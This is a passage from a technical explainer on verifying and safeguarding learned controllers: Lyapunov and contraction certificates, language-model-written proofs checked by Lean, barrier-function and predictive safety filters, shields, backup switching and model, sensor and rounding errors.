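u = ReLU(1 − 3x) − ReLU(−1 − 3x) − 1

Each of the two neurons is either on or off. Three of the four combinations can occur, giving full push one way, full push the other way, or −3x in between. In each, the controller's output is a straight-line function of x. The solver represents the network exactly by assigning a yes-or-no variable to each neuron that could switch, then searches the combinations. A hundred such neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, although the solver can discard most of them in groups. The sine in a pendulum's equations does not fit this format, so the user must first replace it with linear upper and lower bounds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli computed these bounds with the bounding software behind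 α,β-CROWN.

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, then tries one pass of linear bounds, and splits the box into pieces only if both are inconclusive. It can split a piece along its longest side or, usually better, along the variable with the largest influence on the bound. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of pieces at once, while SMT and mixed-integer solvers are poorly suited to such parallel work. α,β-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or, if the time runs out, "unknown".

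Linear bounds are loose for products. This matters in continuous time because dV/dt is the slope of the Lyapunov function V multiplied by the velocity of the state, and both factors are known only within a range. If each of two factors lies between −1 and 1, the linear bounds allow their product to be anywhere from −1 to 1 when both factors are zero, although the true product there is zero. Only splitting the ranges into smaller ones removes this slack.

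Designers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The bounds from α,β-CROWN are differentiable, so training can push the worst-case bound itself below zero, whereas CEGIS works only on individual bad states. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a controller for the planar drone trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS.

### How far the proofs reach

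The two-stage study grades its evidence in three levels. The strongest is formal verification, which proves the decrease condition over the whole region outside the gap. The next is a strong search that finds no counterexample, and the weakest is a large sample of simulated trajectories that all return. Li and colleagues trained each controller with five random seeds. The table gives the strongest level that each system reached, with example times for the proofs.

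| System | State variables | Strongest grade reached | Proof time, α,β-CROWN | Proof time, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Proof | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Mass pushed by a force | 2 | Proof | 3.0 s | 359 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Proof | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | Proof | 3.9 s | 1,709 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | Proof | 3.8 s | 114 s |
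| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 2 | Proof | 3.7 s | 142 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Proof | 76,443 s | No answer |
| Planar quadrotor (drone) | 6 | Counterexample search | 209,504 s, for invariance of one set only | None reported |
| Planar vertical take-off aircraft; ducted fan | 6 | Counterexample search | None | None |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Sampled trajectories | None | None |

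On the two-variable systems, dReal took between 30 and 10,000 times as long as α,β-CROWN. Li and colleagues also developed α,β-CROWN, so their comparison isn't neutral, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The four-variable cart-pole proof took 21 hours, about 20,000 times as long as the two-variable proofs. With each variable divided into 20 pieces, two more variables would multiply the work by only 400. The actual increase was larger, presumably because the bounds also become looser as the model grows, so the pieces have to be smaller.

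For the planar quadrotor, verification took 58 hours of computing and proved a much weaker result. The verifier checked only a very thin band around the level set V ≤ 0.2, which shows that a drone starting inside the set never leaves it. The verifier did not prove that the drone returns to hovering; the evidence for that comes from the counterexample search.

With twelve variables, the first stage of training worked reliably but the second did not. A longer search could often find states where V, the candidate Lyapunov function, rose, so V was not valid. Li and colleagues then simulated more than a million trajectories from inside the claimed region, and all converged. By the rule of three, this supports a claim that fewer than about three in a million starting states drawn the same way would fail, but it cannot exclude a small region of starting states that fail.

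The regions were several times larger than those from earlier methods on most of the two-variable systems, about 330 times larger on the cart-pole, and up to 150,000 times larger on the planar quadrotor. The quadrotor figure is based on the counterexample search rather than a proof. The gap around the operating point was below 0.1 per cent of the region on every system, and 0.003 per cent on the cart-pole.

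### Lyapunov networks with built-in structure

If V is positive by construction, the verifier only has to prove the decrease condition. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several ways of building such a V, and the most successful was the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet. It computes V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that multiplies every distance by a factor between two chosen numbers, μ and ν. V is therefore zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights. The farthest point of a level set is at most ν/μ times as far from the operating point as the nearest one, which limits how long and thin the set can be.

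This approach was tested on a pendulum and on a vehicle following a circular path, with controllers of only 177 weights and a mixed-integer solver on a desktop computer. Each proof was followed by attempts to extend it outwards in rings without retraining. On the pendulum, the certified area averaged 821 with a PLNet, 324 with an ordinary quadratic function and 194 with an unstructured network. Training and proof together took about four minutes. On the path-tracking problem, the quadratic function did better, averaging 56 against 24 for the PLNet. A more flexible Lyapunov function V therefore does not always give a larger certified area, at least with two state variables.

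### Contraction

A Lyapunov function proves that a system returns to one operating point, but a walking robot or a drone has to follow a moving target. Contraction analysis covers this case by showing that any two trajectories of the closed loop approach each other. If one of them is the planned path, the other converges to it.

The approach depends on how distance is measured. If the worked plant starts at 0.8 and at 0.9, both states return, but the one nearer the edge returns more slowly, and after 1.2 seconds the distance between them has grown from 0.1 to 0.33. The distance instead shrinks from 5 to 1.5 when it is measured by 1/(1 − x), which stretches distances near the edge. A contraction metric is a rule of this kind for measuring distance, and it can be a trained network.

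Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a metric for a quadrotor with ten state variables. They included the verifier's bounds in the training loss, so a loss of zero proves stability. The proof involves a ten-by-ten matrix whose entries are known only as ranges. Checking every combination of the entries' extreme values would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, but an older theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They divided the region into 100 pieces by roll and pitch angle, and the procedure took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

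That is far beyond the cart-pole in both size and speed, but the result is weaker than proving a region of attraction. The proof shows that trajectories approach each other while they remain in the region, but not that they stay there. The controller may also command more than the motors can deliver. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

Under the paper's bounds, the metric may stretch lengths by any factor between 1 and √50, or about 7, and the region extends only 0.39 radians in roll and pitch. For a drone hovering at the centre, the simple version of the guarantee therefore covers only starting states within 0.39/7, or about 0.056, of the planned one, measured as a single distance that combines metres, metres per second and radians. The exact guaranteed region may be larger but is hard to compute. The controller did much better in simulation, where trajectories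 from random states across the whole region converged, although some left the region on the way.

### Certificates written by a language model

All these methods produce V as a network, which makes the proof numerical. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write V as an explicit formula, along with one for the controller if needed. The software turns the claim into a list of inequalities, tests them on sampled states and sends those that pass to SMT solvers, which get 30 seconds for each inequality. Any that the solvers cannot settle go to Lean, a proof assistant that uses a small program to check every step of a written proof. The language model writes the proof but may not change the statement being proved, and the software rejects proofs with missing steps. If a candidate fails, the software returns the counterexample or error message to the model for another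 attempt.

One example is a two-variable plant whose equations contain a cosine and whose state is unbounded. Neither dReal nor Z3 can handle the inequality needed to prove stability, and a third solver timed out. Lean accepted a language model's third attempt at a proof.

The system verified 81 of 105 problems, compared with about 63 when the model had one attempt and no feedback. The SMT solvers alone would not have resolved 22 of the 81. The problems include stability, regions of attraction and safe sets, and 25 of them have five or more state variables.

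Lean works with exact mathematics, so these proofs, like the hand proof for u = −3x, need no gap around the operating point. SMT solvers that work with tolerances give less definite answers. When dReal reports a possible counterexample, it may have found one only for a slightly relaxed condition, and Cao and colleagues treat that answer as inconclusive. The language model does not have to be trusted, because a wrong formula fails the check. But the method suits controllers that fit in a short formula. The inequalities for a network with 10,000 weights would be far too long for anyone to write a proof about.

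### Plants known only from data

Every proof so far assumes that the designer has the plant's equations. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* requires only a list of terms that may appear in the equations, and the designer estimates their coefficients from measurements. If an engineer knows that the example plant has the form dx/dt = ax + bu but not the values of a and b, two measurements are enough to find them. At x = 0.5 with u = 0, the state grows at a rate of 0.5, so a is 1. At x = 0 with u = 1, it grows at a rate of 1, so b is 1.

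If each measured rate may be wrong by 0.05, a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.95 and 1.05, and the proof has to hold for every plant in that range. It holds near zero, because a − 3b is at most −1.75. With the actuator at full strength, the state falls only while x is below b/a, which could be as small as 0.86. The certified region of attraction therefore shrinks from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.86, though better measurements would enlarge it. The paper does the equivalent for neural controllers by including the measurement errors in the conditions it proves. Its list of terms may include unnecessary ones, but if the list omits a term that the real plant has, the proof does not apply to that plant.

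### Humanoids and power plants

A humanoid with 30 motorised joints has 72 state variables: an angle and a speed for each joint, six numbers for the body's position and orientation, and six for how fast these change. Motor temperatures and the controller's own memory would add more. A coarse reactor model has 100 state variables if it divides the core into 20 layers and tracks power, iodine, xenon, fuel temperature and water temperature in each. A plant simulator has 1,200 if it splits the pipes and vessels into 400 volumes and tracks three quantities in each.

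The cart-pole has four state variables. For the humanoid, the contraction method would need 2⁷² sign tests per piece, which would take about 150,000 years at a billion tests per second. Faster computers will not make this practical, but a method that exploits the structure of the machine might, for example by proving something about each leg separately and then about how the legs interact.

Sampling trajectories works for systems of any size, so it is the easiest evidence for a humanoid's maker to collect. The maker can also prove stability for a simplified model of the robot, such as a rigid pole on a moving base (the cart-pole). That proof takes about a day of computing, but it does not cover the robot's knees, which the model leaves out.

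## Running an unproven controller behind a proven safeguard

The stability proofs described so far cover systems with up to about ten state variables, while a humanoid has about 70. Another approach leaves the learning controller unproven and lets it only propose actions. A second, simpler component checks each proposal and changes it if it could lead to a hazard. The safety argument then covers that component and the plant. If the argument holds for every possible proposal, it remains valid when the controller is retrained, and the controller may even keep learning in use.

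For the worked plant, dx/dt = x + u + d, it is much easier to prove a safeguard than a neural network controller. A proof about a network with 10,000 weights has to bound its output at every state. A safeguard that keeps x at or below 0.8 only needs an actuator strong enough to hold the state at that limit, which this plant has.

### Control barrier functions

Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. For the worked plant's upper limit, h = 0.8 − x. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a set is invariant exactly when h does not fall anywhere on the edge, apart from some technical conditions. His rule restricts nothing until the state has reached the edge. A control barrier function (CBF) extends the rule to the inside of the set. It requires that in every state some permitted action u achieves

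dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. The margin h may shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets, so it never reaches zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain why a Lyapunov function is too strict for this job. It makes every smaller level set invariant too, so a state at 0.1 could never move out to 0.5, although that move is harmless.

In the worked plant, dh/dt = −(x + u + d). With the worst disturbance, d = 0.1, the inequality becomes

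u ≤ α(0.8 − x) − x − 0.1

With α = 1, the inequality becomes u ≤ 0.7 − 2x. At x = 0.5, u can be at most −0.3, so the filter changes a proposed +0.2 to −0.3 and leaves a proposed −0.6 unchanged. A mirror-image inequality protects the lower limit.

A machine with several actuators has many actions that satisfy the inequality, and the filter picks the one closest to the proposal:

minimise ½‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

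This is a quadratic program (an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints), and a computer can solve it at every control step. With one constraint and no actuator limits, a short formula gives the answer.

The number α sets how early the filter acts. At x = 0.5 it allows u up to −0.3 with α = 1 and up to 0.9 with α = 5. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing filters built on invariant sets typically act only at the edge of the set, which resembles a very large α. The paper's version adds one parameter for tuning how early the filter acts. The paper also describes a fast approximation of the filter, trained for machines with little computing time, but the guarantee covers only the exact version.

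The guarantee can also fail if the computer is too slow. Suppose the filter for the plant in the worked example updates every 0.8 seconds. At x = 0.5 it sets u = −0.3 and holds that value, and under the worst disturbance x reaches 0.87 before the next update. With updates every 0.1 seconds, any α up to 9.5 is safe.

A barrier filter can also leave a machine stuck. Suppose the learner always proposes +1 and there is no disturbance. The filter with α = 1 then gives dx/dt = 0.7 − x, so the robot settles at a lean of 0.7, where it is safe but does nothing useful. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites a 2020 paper on unwanted stable equilibria that such quadratic programs create. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) cites a study of limit cycles and unbounded trajectories under these filters.

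### When no permitted action exists

The inequality is useful only if the actuator can satisfy it. If the hazard in the worked plant moves to 0.95, an engineer might write h = 0.95 − x. With α = 1, the filter then allows u up to 0.85 − 2x. If the learner pushes outwards from x = 0.5 against the worst disturbance, the state leaves the recoverable set at 0.9 after 2.2 seconds. The filter's quadratic program still has a solution until 2.9 seconds, when x reaches 0.925 and u must be the full −1. After that it has none. Changing α doesn't help, because h is zero at the limit and α has no effect there, so the engineer has to use h = 0.9 − x.

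*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for whether the filter has a solution throughout a region, for plants with linear equations and linear limits. The tests also separate conflicts that a different gain would resolve from conflicts that no gain can resolve.

For nonlinear plants, Ames and colleagues describe building a suitable h from an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking. The value of h at each state is the smallest margin that would occur if the manoeuvre started there. For the car approaching a wall, h is the distance minus v²/2a. Computing h usually means simulating the manoeuvre, and the filter also needs the slope of h in every direction, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

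Noise can push a state slightly past the limit even when h is valid. The CBF condition then drives it back, and *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how well this recovery works when the model has errors. With the limit at 0.8 and α = 1, the worked plant's filter has a solution up to x = 0.85. Between 0.85 and 0.9 it has none, although a full push of −1 would still bring the state back. The software therefore needs a rule for this case, and repeating the last valid action would be a bad one.

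### Limits that act through several derivatives

A motor directly changes a robot arm's acceleration, not its position. If the arm is at position p, moving at speed v towards a wall at 0.8 metres, then h = 0.8 − p and dh/dt = −v. The action u does not appear in dh/dt, so the filter cannot use the inequality to choose an action.

Ames and colleagues solve this by applying the rule twice. Define a second function h₁ = dh/dt + 2h = 2(0.8 − p) − v, and require dh₁/dt ≥ −2h₁. This works out as

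u ≤ 4(0.8 − p) − 4v

At a distance of 0.4 metres and a speed of 0.6 metres per second, the arm must brake at 0.8 metres per second squared or more. The guarantee covers only states where h₁ is also positive, so at 0.4 metres the speed must not exceed 0.8 metres per second. Ames and colleagues used this construction to make a simulated two-legged robot place its feet on stepping stones.

### Predictive safety filters

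A predictive filter checks safety by planning ahead, so it doesn't need a formula for the recoverable set. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), a program searches at every step for a plan of N actions that respects all limits and ends in a terminal set, a small region where a simple proven controller can keep the plant safe from then on. The plan's first action has to be as close as possible to the learner's proposal. If the program finds a plan, it applies the first action and stores the rest. If it finds none at the next step, it follows the stored plan and then hands over to the proven controller.

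In the worked plant, suppose the controller updates every 0.1 seconds, the terminal controller is u = −3x for |x| ≤ 0.3, and the backup plan is to push at full strength until x is back at 0.3. With a horizon of one second, the filter allows proposals up to 0.88 at x = 0.5, so the proposed +0.2 passes unchanged. But it never lets x rise above 0.66, because the backup plan could not be sure to bring x back to 0.3 within the horizon from any higher. To use the whole range up to 0.8, the filter needs a horizon of 1.9 seconds.

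The plan depends on the model, and errors grow quickly in an unstable plant. If the filter fixed a list of actions in advance, the disturbance alone would leave x uncertain by 1.0 after 1.8 seconds, which is more than the distance from zero to the limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits along the plan and guarantee safety with a chosen probability. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting.

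Three years later, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) reported in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They added a second optimisation that always has a solution because it may exceed the limits at a penalty. Its solution steers the plant back to states where the original filter works.

### Blending on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their software simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state, here a level 180-degree turn, and records the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

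u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−β × margin)

When the margin is zero, the backup has full control. In the example plant, with a margin of 0.3, β = 5 and a backup command of −1, the backup's weight λ is 0.22, so a proposed command of +0.2 becomes −0.07. The method doesn't need the slopes of h, which made it practical for an aircraft model with eight state variables.

A human pilot took the learner's place and deliberately tried to break the limits, in 14 test points over five flights.

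| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the pilot | 0.2 to 4 g | Exceeded by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Kept, with mild bouncing while the pilot pushed against the limit |
| Geofence, the edge of the permitted airspace | A straight boundary | Kept while the pilot steered towards it for about 25 seconds |

The load exceeded its limit because the software only clamped the command. It relied on a simple model of how the aircraft responds, and the real response overshot. The bouncing occurred because λ rose and fell as control passed back and forth. A stronger λ would have reduced it, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority. The filter also activated well above the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a danger that none of the programmed limits covered.

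The paper reports a 100 per cent success rate, which evidently does not count the small load violations. Even 14 random trials without a failure would support only the claim that the failure probability is below about one in five, and these trials were not random. Singletary runs a company that develops such filters. Still, the tests show that the method can run on a full-size aircraft against a determined opponent.

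### Shields for discrete decisions

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as starting or stopping a pump. A shield is a table of the actions permitted in each situation, and it blocks all others. Engineers compute it by crossing out every hazardous situation, then every action that might lead to a crossed-out situation, then every situation with no actions left. They repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

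Suppose a boiler is safe while it holds between 1 and 6 units of water. Each minute, 1 or 2 units leave as steam, and the pump adds 3 if it is running. An order to start or stop the pump takes effect a minute later.

| Pump now | Water level | Permitted order |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 or 2 | None, too late |
| Off | 3 or 4 | Start |
| Off | 5 | Either |
| Off | 6 | Stay off |
| On | 1 | Keep running |
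| On | 2 | Either |
| On | 3 or 4 | Stop |
| On | 5 or 6 | None, too late |

At level 2 with the pump off, the water is still within limits, but the boiler may run dry before the pump starts. The shield therefore has to act at level 4, even though that level looks safe. The learner has a choice in only two of the eight usable situations, and a bigger drum would give it more choice. The table is correct only if steam demand never exceeds 2 units. If demand can reach 3, the boiler can run dry from level 3 even after the shield orders the pump to start.

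### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, the learner runs the plant until a monitor switches to a simple, proven backup controller. The backup can be much less capable than the learner, since it only has to keep the plant safe. Engineers must prove that the backup keeps the plant within limits from some set of states, and that the monitor, allowing for the delay, always switches while the state is still in that set. For the worked plant with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the trigger calculated earlier is 0.62.

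The system also needs a rule for when the learner gets control back. If it gets control back when x is just below 0.62, a bad learner triggers the monitor again almost at once, so the engineer might wait until x has fallen to 0.3. A learner that always pushes outwards against the worst disturbance then has control for 0.3 seconds, including the delay, and the backup needs 1.8 seconds to bring the state back, so the learner runs the plant for about a seventh of the time. A filter that adjusts individual actions wastes less of a good learner's skill, which is why Singletary and colleagues call full switching disruptive.

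The safeguard can fail if the monitor switches to the backup controller too late. It can also fail if the backup is a PID controller that has kept running while disconnected. Its integral term adds up an error that the controller can't correct, so its first command after the switch may be at full strength in the wrong direction.

### Protection systems

A protection system measures a few quantities with its own sensors and shuts the plant down when one crosses a set trip value, whatever the controller proposes. Engineers have to show that the trip value leaves enough time to shut down even if the quantity grows as fast as it can, and that the plant has a safe state to go to. They don't need to know how the learning controller works to show this.

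Separate sensors matter because a filter's protection depends on accurate measurements. Suppose the learner and the barrier filter with α = 1 share a sensor that reads e too low. Under the worst disturbance, a learner pushing outwards then brings the worked plant to rest at 0.8 + 2e instead of 0.8. With an error of 0.05, the state ends up at 0.9, the edge of the recoverable set. There the filter receives a reading of 0.85 and commands its full −1, which only holds the state in place. A protection system using the same sensor would receive the same false reading.

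Shutting down interrupts production and brings its own risk. After a reactor trip, the cooling system has to remove the decay heat. If cooling fails after one trip in 10,000, a plant that trips once a year would lose cooling this way about once in 10,000 years. If a learning controller caused a trip every month, that would happen about once in 830 years.

### A safeguard that is itself learned

Some researchers train the safeguard too. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) start from a conventional adaptive controller for a robot arm and let a trained policy add a limited torque. A second network supplies a Lyapunov function V, and a third estimates effects that the model omits. A shield then changes the torque as little as possible to enforce dV/dt ≤ −αV, as a barrier filter does for its own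 inequality.

The test used a simulated two-joint arm carrying 0 to 1.5 kilograms. With 0.4 kilograms, near the centre of the training range, the tracking error fell by 41 per cent, from 0.417 to 0.247 radians. With five times the friction, it fell by 24 per cent. Using the conventional controller's own Lyapunov function in the shield reduced the error by only 5 per cent at normal friction, so most of the gain came from the learned V.

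The learned system performed poorly at other loads. In a sweep of eight loads at two friction levels, it beat the conventional controller in three of 16 cases, according to the table. The text reports another win at 0.2 kilograms, but this is inconsistent with the table. With no load and normal friction, the learned system's error was 22.1 radians, compared with 0.50 for the conventional controller, so the arm spun round several times.

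Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace the instability partly to the shield. Its correction divides by the square of b, a measure of how strongly the torque affects V. When b is nearly zero, rounding errors produce large torques. When b is exactly zero, no torque can change how fast V rises or falls, so no permitted action exists unless V is already falling fast enough. Switching the shield off near such states reduced the instability but did not remove it.

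The proof that covers model errors requires an extra safety margin in the shield. With that margin, the system did 6 per cent worse than the conventional controller at normal friction and 13 per cent worse at high friction. The 41 per cent gain comes from a version without the margin, which therefore lacks the proven protection against model errors. During training, the error once jumped to 15.7 radians even with the shield running, before the software restored an earlier version of the networks.

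A second simulation used an arm with seven joints and 35 variables in its extended state. The system tracked 1.7 per cent worse than a conventional controller that had an exact model, and the shield changed about 36 per cent of the actions. When training resumed from an earlier checkpoint, the share of changed actions rose to about 70 per cent, and changing the reward did not reduce it. The learned V had adapted to the old policy and penalised departures from it.

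Nobody has proved this V correct over a whole region, so the learned certificate is, like the controller, an unproven component. The paper gives a statistical bound based on samples but reports that the bound is not useful above ten dimensions. The verifier that Li and colleagues use for Lyapunov functions can also check barrier conditions over a box of states, but it has proved stability only for systems with far fewer than the 35 variables here.

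### Does the learner still need analysing?

Wabersich and Zeilinger wrote in 2018 that a predictive filter lets any reinforcement learning algorithm run "out-of-the-box" on a dangerous plant. Singletary and colleagues expect their add-on to let new algorithms run on machines without adding safety risk. Both groups reason that the guarantee holds for every action the learner proposes, so it doesn't depend on how good the learner is. For the plant in the worked example, even a learner built to cause harm can't get x past 0.8 if the sensor, the actuator and the model are right.

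The difficulty now lies in meeting those conditions. Singletary and colleagues call constructing invariant sets perhaps the most fundamental challenge in the field, and they state that their assurances depend on the chosen model. The 2021 paper by Wabersich and Zeilinger addresses the small model errors that can defeat the 2018 filter. Someone still has to find the recoverable set, or a backup that defines part of it, and check the switching logic.

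How often the safeguard has to correct the learner also matters. IEC 61508 applies its easier limits only to safety functions that act no more than once a year. A shield that corrects 36 per cent of the actions at 1,000 steps a second is in continuous use, so it would have to meet the limits on dangerous failures per hour.

Estimating how often a learning controller triggers its safeguard is much easier than proving the controller safe. Suppose a boiler's trained controller runs for three years without triggering the burner shutdown. By the rule of three, this supports a rate below one demand on the shutdown per year. If the shutdown has also passed 3,000 realistic tests without failing, it fails at most about once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates gives about 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Showing this by running the controller alone would take 3,400 years. The calculation assumes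 that the shutdown's failures are independent of the conditions that cause the controller to make errors. The three years of operation must also be repeated whenever the controller is retrained.

The maker of a humanoid robot can't use this calculation yet, because the robot has no separate shutdown system to test. The backup would itself be a controller for a machine with about 70 state variables.

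## From the proof to the real machine

A stability certificate is proved for a plant that follows its equations exactly, with sensors that measure the true state and a computer that never rounds. On a real machine, motors wear, sensors drift, the computer has limited precision, and the controller may keep changing after the proof is finished. A proof with some margin can tolerate some of these differences. The worked example shows how much of the margin each one uses up.

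### A weaker motor

Suppose the motor delivers only a fraction b of the commanded push, so that dx/dt = x + bu + d. Near zero, the control law u = −3x then gives dx/dt = (1 − 3b)x + d. With b = 0.5 and no disturbance, this becomes dx/dt = −0.5x, which is still stable. But the strongest possible push is now 0.5, so no controller can bring the state back from beyond 0.5. From x = 0.6, the state reaches the hazard limit of 0.8 after 1.1 seconds.

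| Motor strength | Loop near zero with u = −3x | Edge of recoverable set, no disturbance | Edge of recoverable set, worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Stable | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 90% | Stable | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | Stable | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 30% | Unstable | 0.3 | 0.2 |

As the motor weakens, stability is the last property to fail. The limit of 0.8 holds only if the motor keeps at least 90 per cent of its strength. Below 43 per cent, a steady push of 0.1 topples the robot even from rest, and below one third the loop is unstable even without a push. At 30 per cent, a higher gain would restore stability, but only for states within 0.3 of zero.

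A technician who nudges the robot and watches it recover would miss a motor that has lost half its strength. To check the limit, somebody has to command a full push and measure the response.

### Certificates for a range of plants

A robust certificate proves the Lyapunov condition for every plant in a range. With V = x² and any b between 0.5 and 1, V falls wherever |x| is below 0.5, so the certified region is |x| < 0.5. If the motor is at full strength, the certificate leaves out half of the true region. If the motor might fade to half strength, the designer would need a motor 1.8 times as strong to enforce the limit of 0.8.

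*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* applies this idea to plants whose coefficients come from noisy measurements. Its condition adds two penalties to dV/dt, so V has to fall fast enough to outweigh both. One penalty grows with the assumed measurement error, and the other is large when the data determine the coefficients poorly. In a simulated pendulum test with 50 training samples and errors of up to 0.01, the verifier accepted the result.

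Collecting more samples made the proof harder, because the paper's bound on the total error grows with the number of samples. Random errors would average out over a large data set, but a worst-case bound must hold even if the errors don't average out. The method still succeeded with 1,000 samples.

Near the operating point, the proof relies on a local argument that needs an upper bound on how sharply the closed-loop equations curve. This step is weaker than the rest because the paper estimates the bound from densely sampled points. For a simulated magnet that levitates an iron ball, the verifier leaves out a neighbourhood of radius 0.04 in scaled units, and the local argument covers a radius of 0.0617. If the true curvature were more than 1.54 times the largest sampled value, the local argument would no longer cover the whole neighbourhood.

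### Measured states

The noise in that pendulum test affects only the data used to identify the plant. The proof assumes that the running controller receives the true state, and the paper leaves partial measurements to future work.

A constant sensor error does limited harm in the example plant. If the sensor reads 0.02 too high, u = −3x brings the state to rest at −0.03 instead of zero. At x = 0.8, the controller still pushes hard enough if the sensor reads up to 0.5 too low.

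Most machines don't measure every state variable directly, though. A robot may have to work out its speed from a series of positions. An observer estimates the missing variables by running a model of the plant alongside the real one and correcting the model whenever it differs from the measurements. For the worked plant, an observer with estimate z could follow dz/dt = z + u + 5(x − z), while the controller applies u = −3z. The estimation error is then multiplied by e⁻⁴ every second.

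If the robot starts at x = 0.8 but the estimate starts at zero, the controller does nothing at first, and x rises past the hazard limit to 0.83 before it falls, even without any disturbance. From a start beyond 0.96, x passes 1 and never returns. The proof for true states guaranteed recovery from every start below 1.

A certificate for the complete loop therefore has to include the observer, which usually adds about as many variables as the plant has. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a test problem of this type, in which the verifier has to prove Lyapunov stability for a drone moving in a vertical plane together with its neural controller and neural observer. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the problem, divided it into random pieces of the full region, sized to fit the time limit, so solving one piece does not prove stability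 over the whole region.

### What the model leaves out

Proofs are easier with simple equations, so designers are tempted to simplify their model of the plant. In the next year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the α,β-CROWN team replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them, which removed the sines that slow a verifier down. A successful proof then covers only the approximation, and somebody still has to bound how much it differs from the drone.

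Models often omit contact, friction and flexible parts. Many methods assume that nearby states and actions have similar effects. A collision can violate this assumption because the forces change almost instantly when a robot's foot lands or its wheel hits a doorstep.

If friction in the worked plant's gearbox blocks every command weaker than 0.1, the controller has no effect while |x| is below 0.033. The state drifts out to that distance and stays near it. That is well within the limit of 0.8, but the loop is no longer asymptotically stable.

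Flexible parts add delay, which limits the gain just as slow updates do. If the motor and a flexible coupling each add a lag of 0.1 seconds, the plant in the worked example is stable only for gains between 1 and 16.2.

An engineer can treat the total gap between model and machine as an extra disturbance. At x = 0.8, the state falls at a rate of at least 0.1 even under the worst permitted disturbance, so the proof still holds if the real rate of change differs from the modelled one by less than 0.1. Hardware tests can measure this difference, but only in the states they cover. The small load violations in the F-16 tests came from such a gap, and Saab's comparison of real and simulated landings showed that the pilot can also contribute to the gap.

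Some researchers avoid using a model. Shen (2025), in *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, fits a Lyapunov function V to recorded trajectories. To tolerate noise, the method accepts dV/dt ≤ ε for a small positive ε, so V may rise slightly and an unstable controller can pass. In the worked example, the controller u = −0.9x with V = x² gives dV/dt = 0.2x². If ε is 0.01 and every recording stays within 0.2 of zero, the controller passes the test although the state is drifting away from zero. The method checks only the recorded trajectories, and the paper gives no experimental results.

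### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation. A verifier usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact, and the verifier's own calculations are rounded too. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that these rounding errors can invalidate a proof.

One study used image classifiers and a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. For each of 64 images, the researchers dimmed the picture until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the classification. They then searched for changes of the permitted size that brought the network close to a different answer, and added random perturbations of about two parts in ten million. They repeated this for five common ways of computing the same network on processors and graphics cards. In 82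 of the 320 combinations of image and method, they found a change in classification that the verifier had ruled out. The fastest but least precise graphics-card method failed for 32 of the 64 images.

The bound-propagation verifier CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, accepted 29 of 32 original images from one data set but none of the dimmed versions. Its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard could still build a special network that misled CROWN, so the margin was not a guarantee.

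In these tests, an attacker searched for the worst possible input. Ordinary rounding is harmless for a stable loop with a comfortable margin. An error of 10⁻⁷ in u would move the resting point of the plant in the worked example by 5 × 10⁻⁸. Even a cheap processor that gets u wrong by 0.004 would reduce the region of attraction only from 1 to 0.996. Rounding becomes a problem when the proven margin is as small as the rounding error, or when the network subtracts very large numbers from each other, which magnifies the error.

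A dishonest supplier could exploit this. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can behave well in the verifier and badly on the machine. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also argue that a proof covering the deployed arithmetic takes significantly more computation.

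Jia and Rinard consider several remedies:

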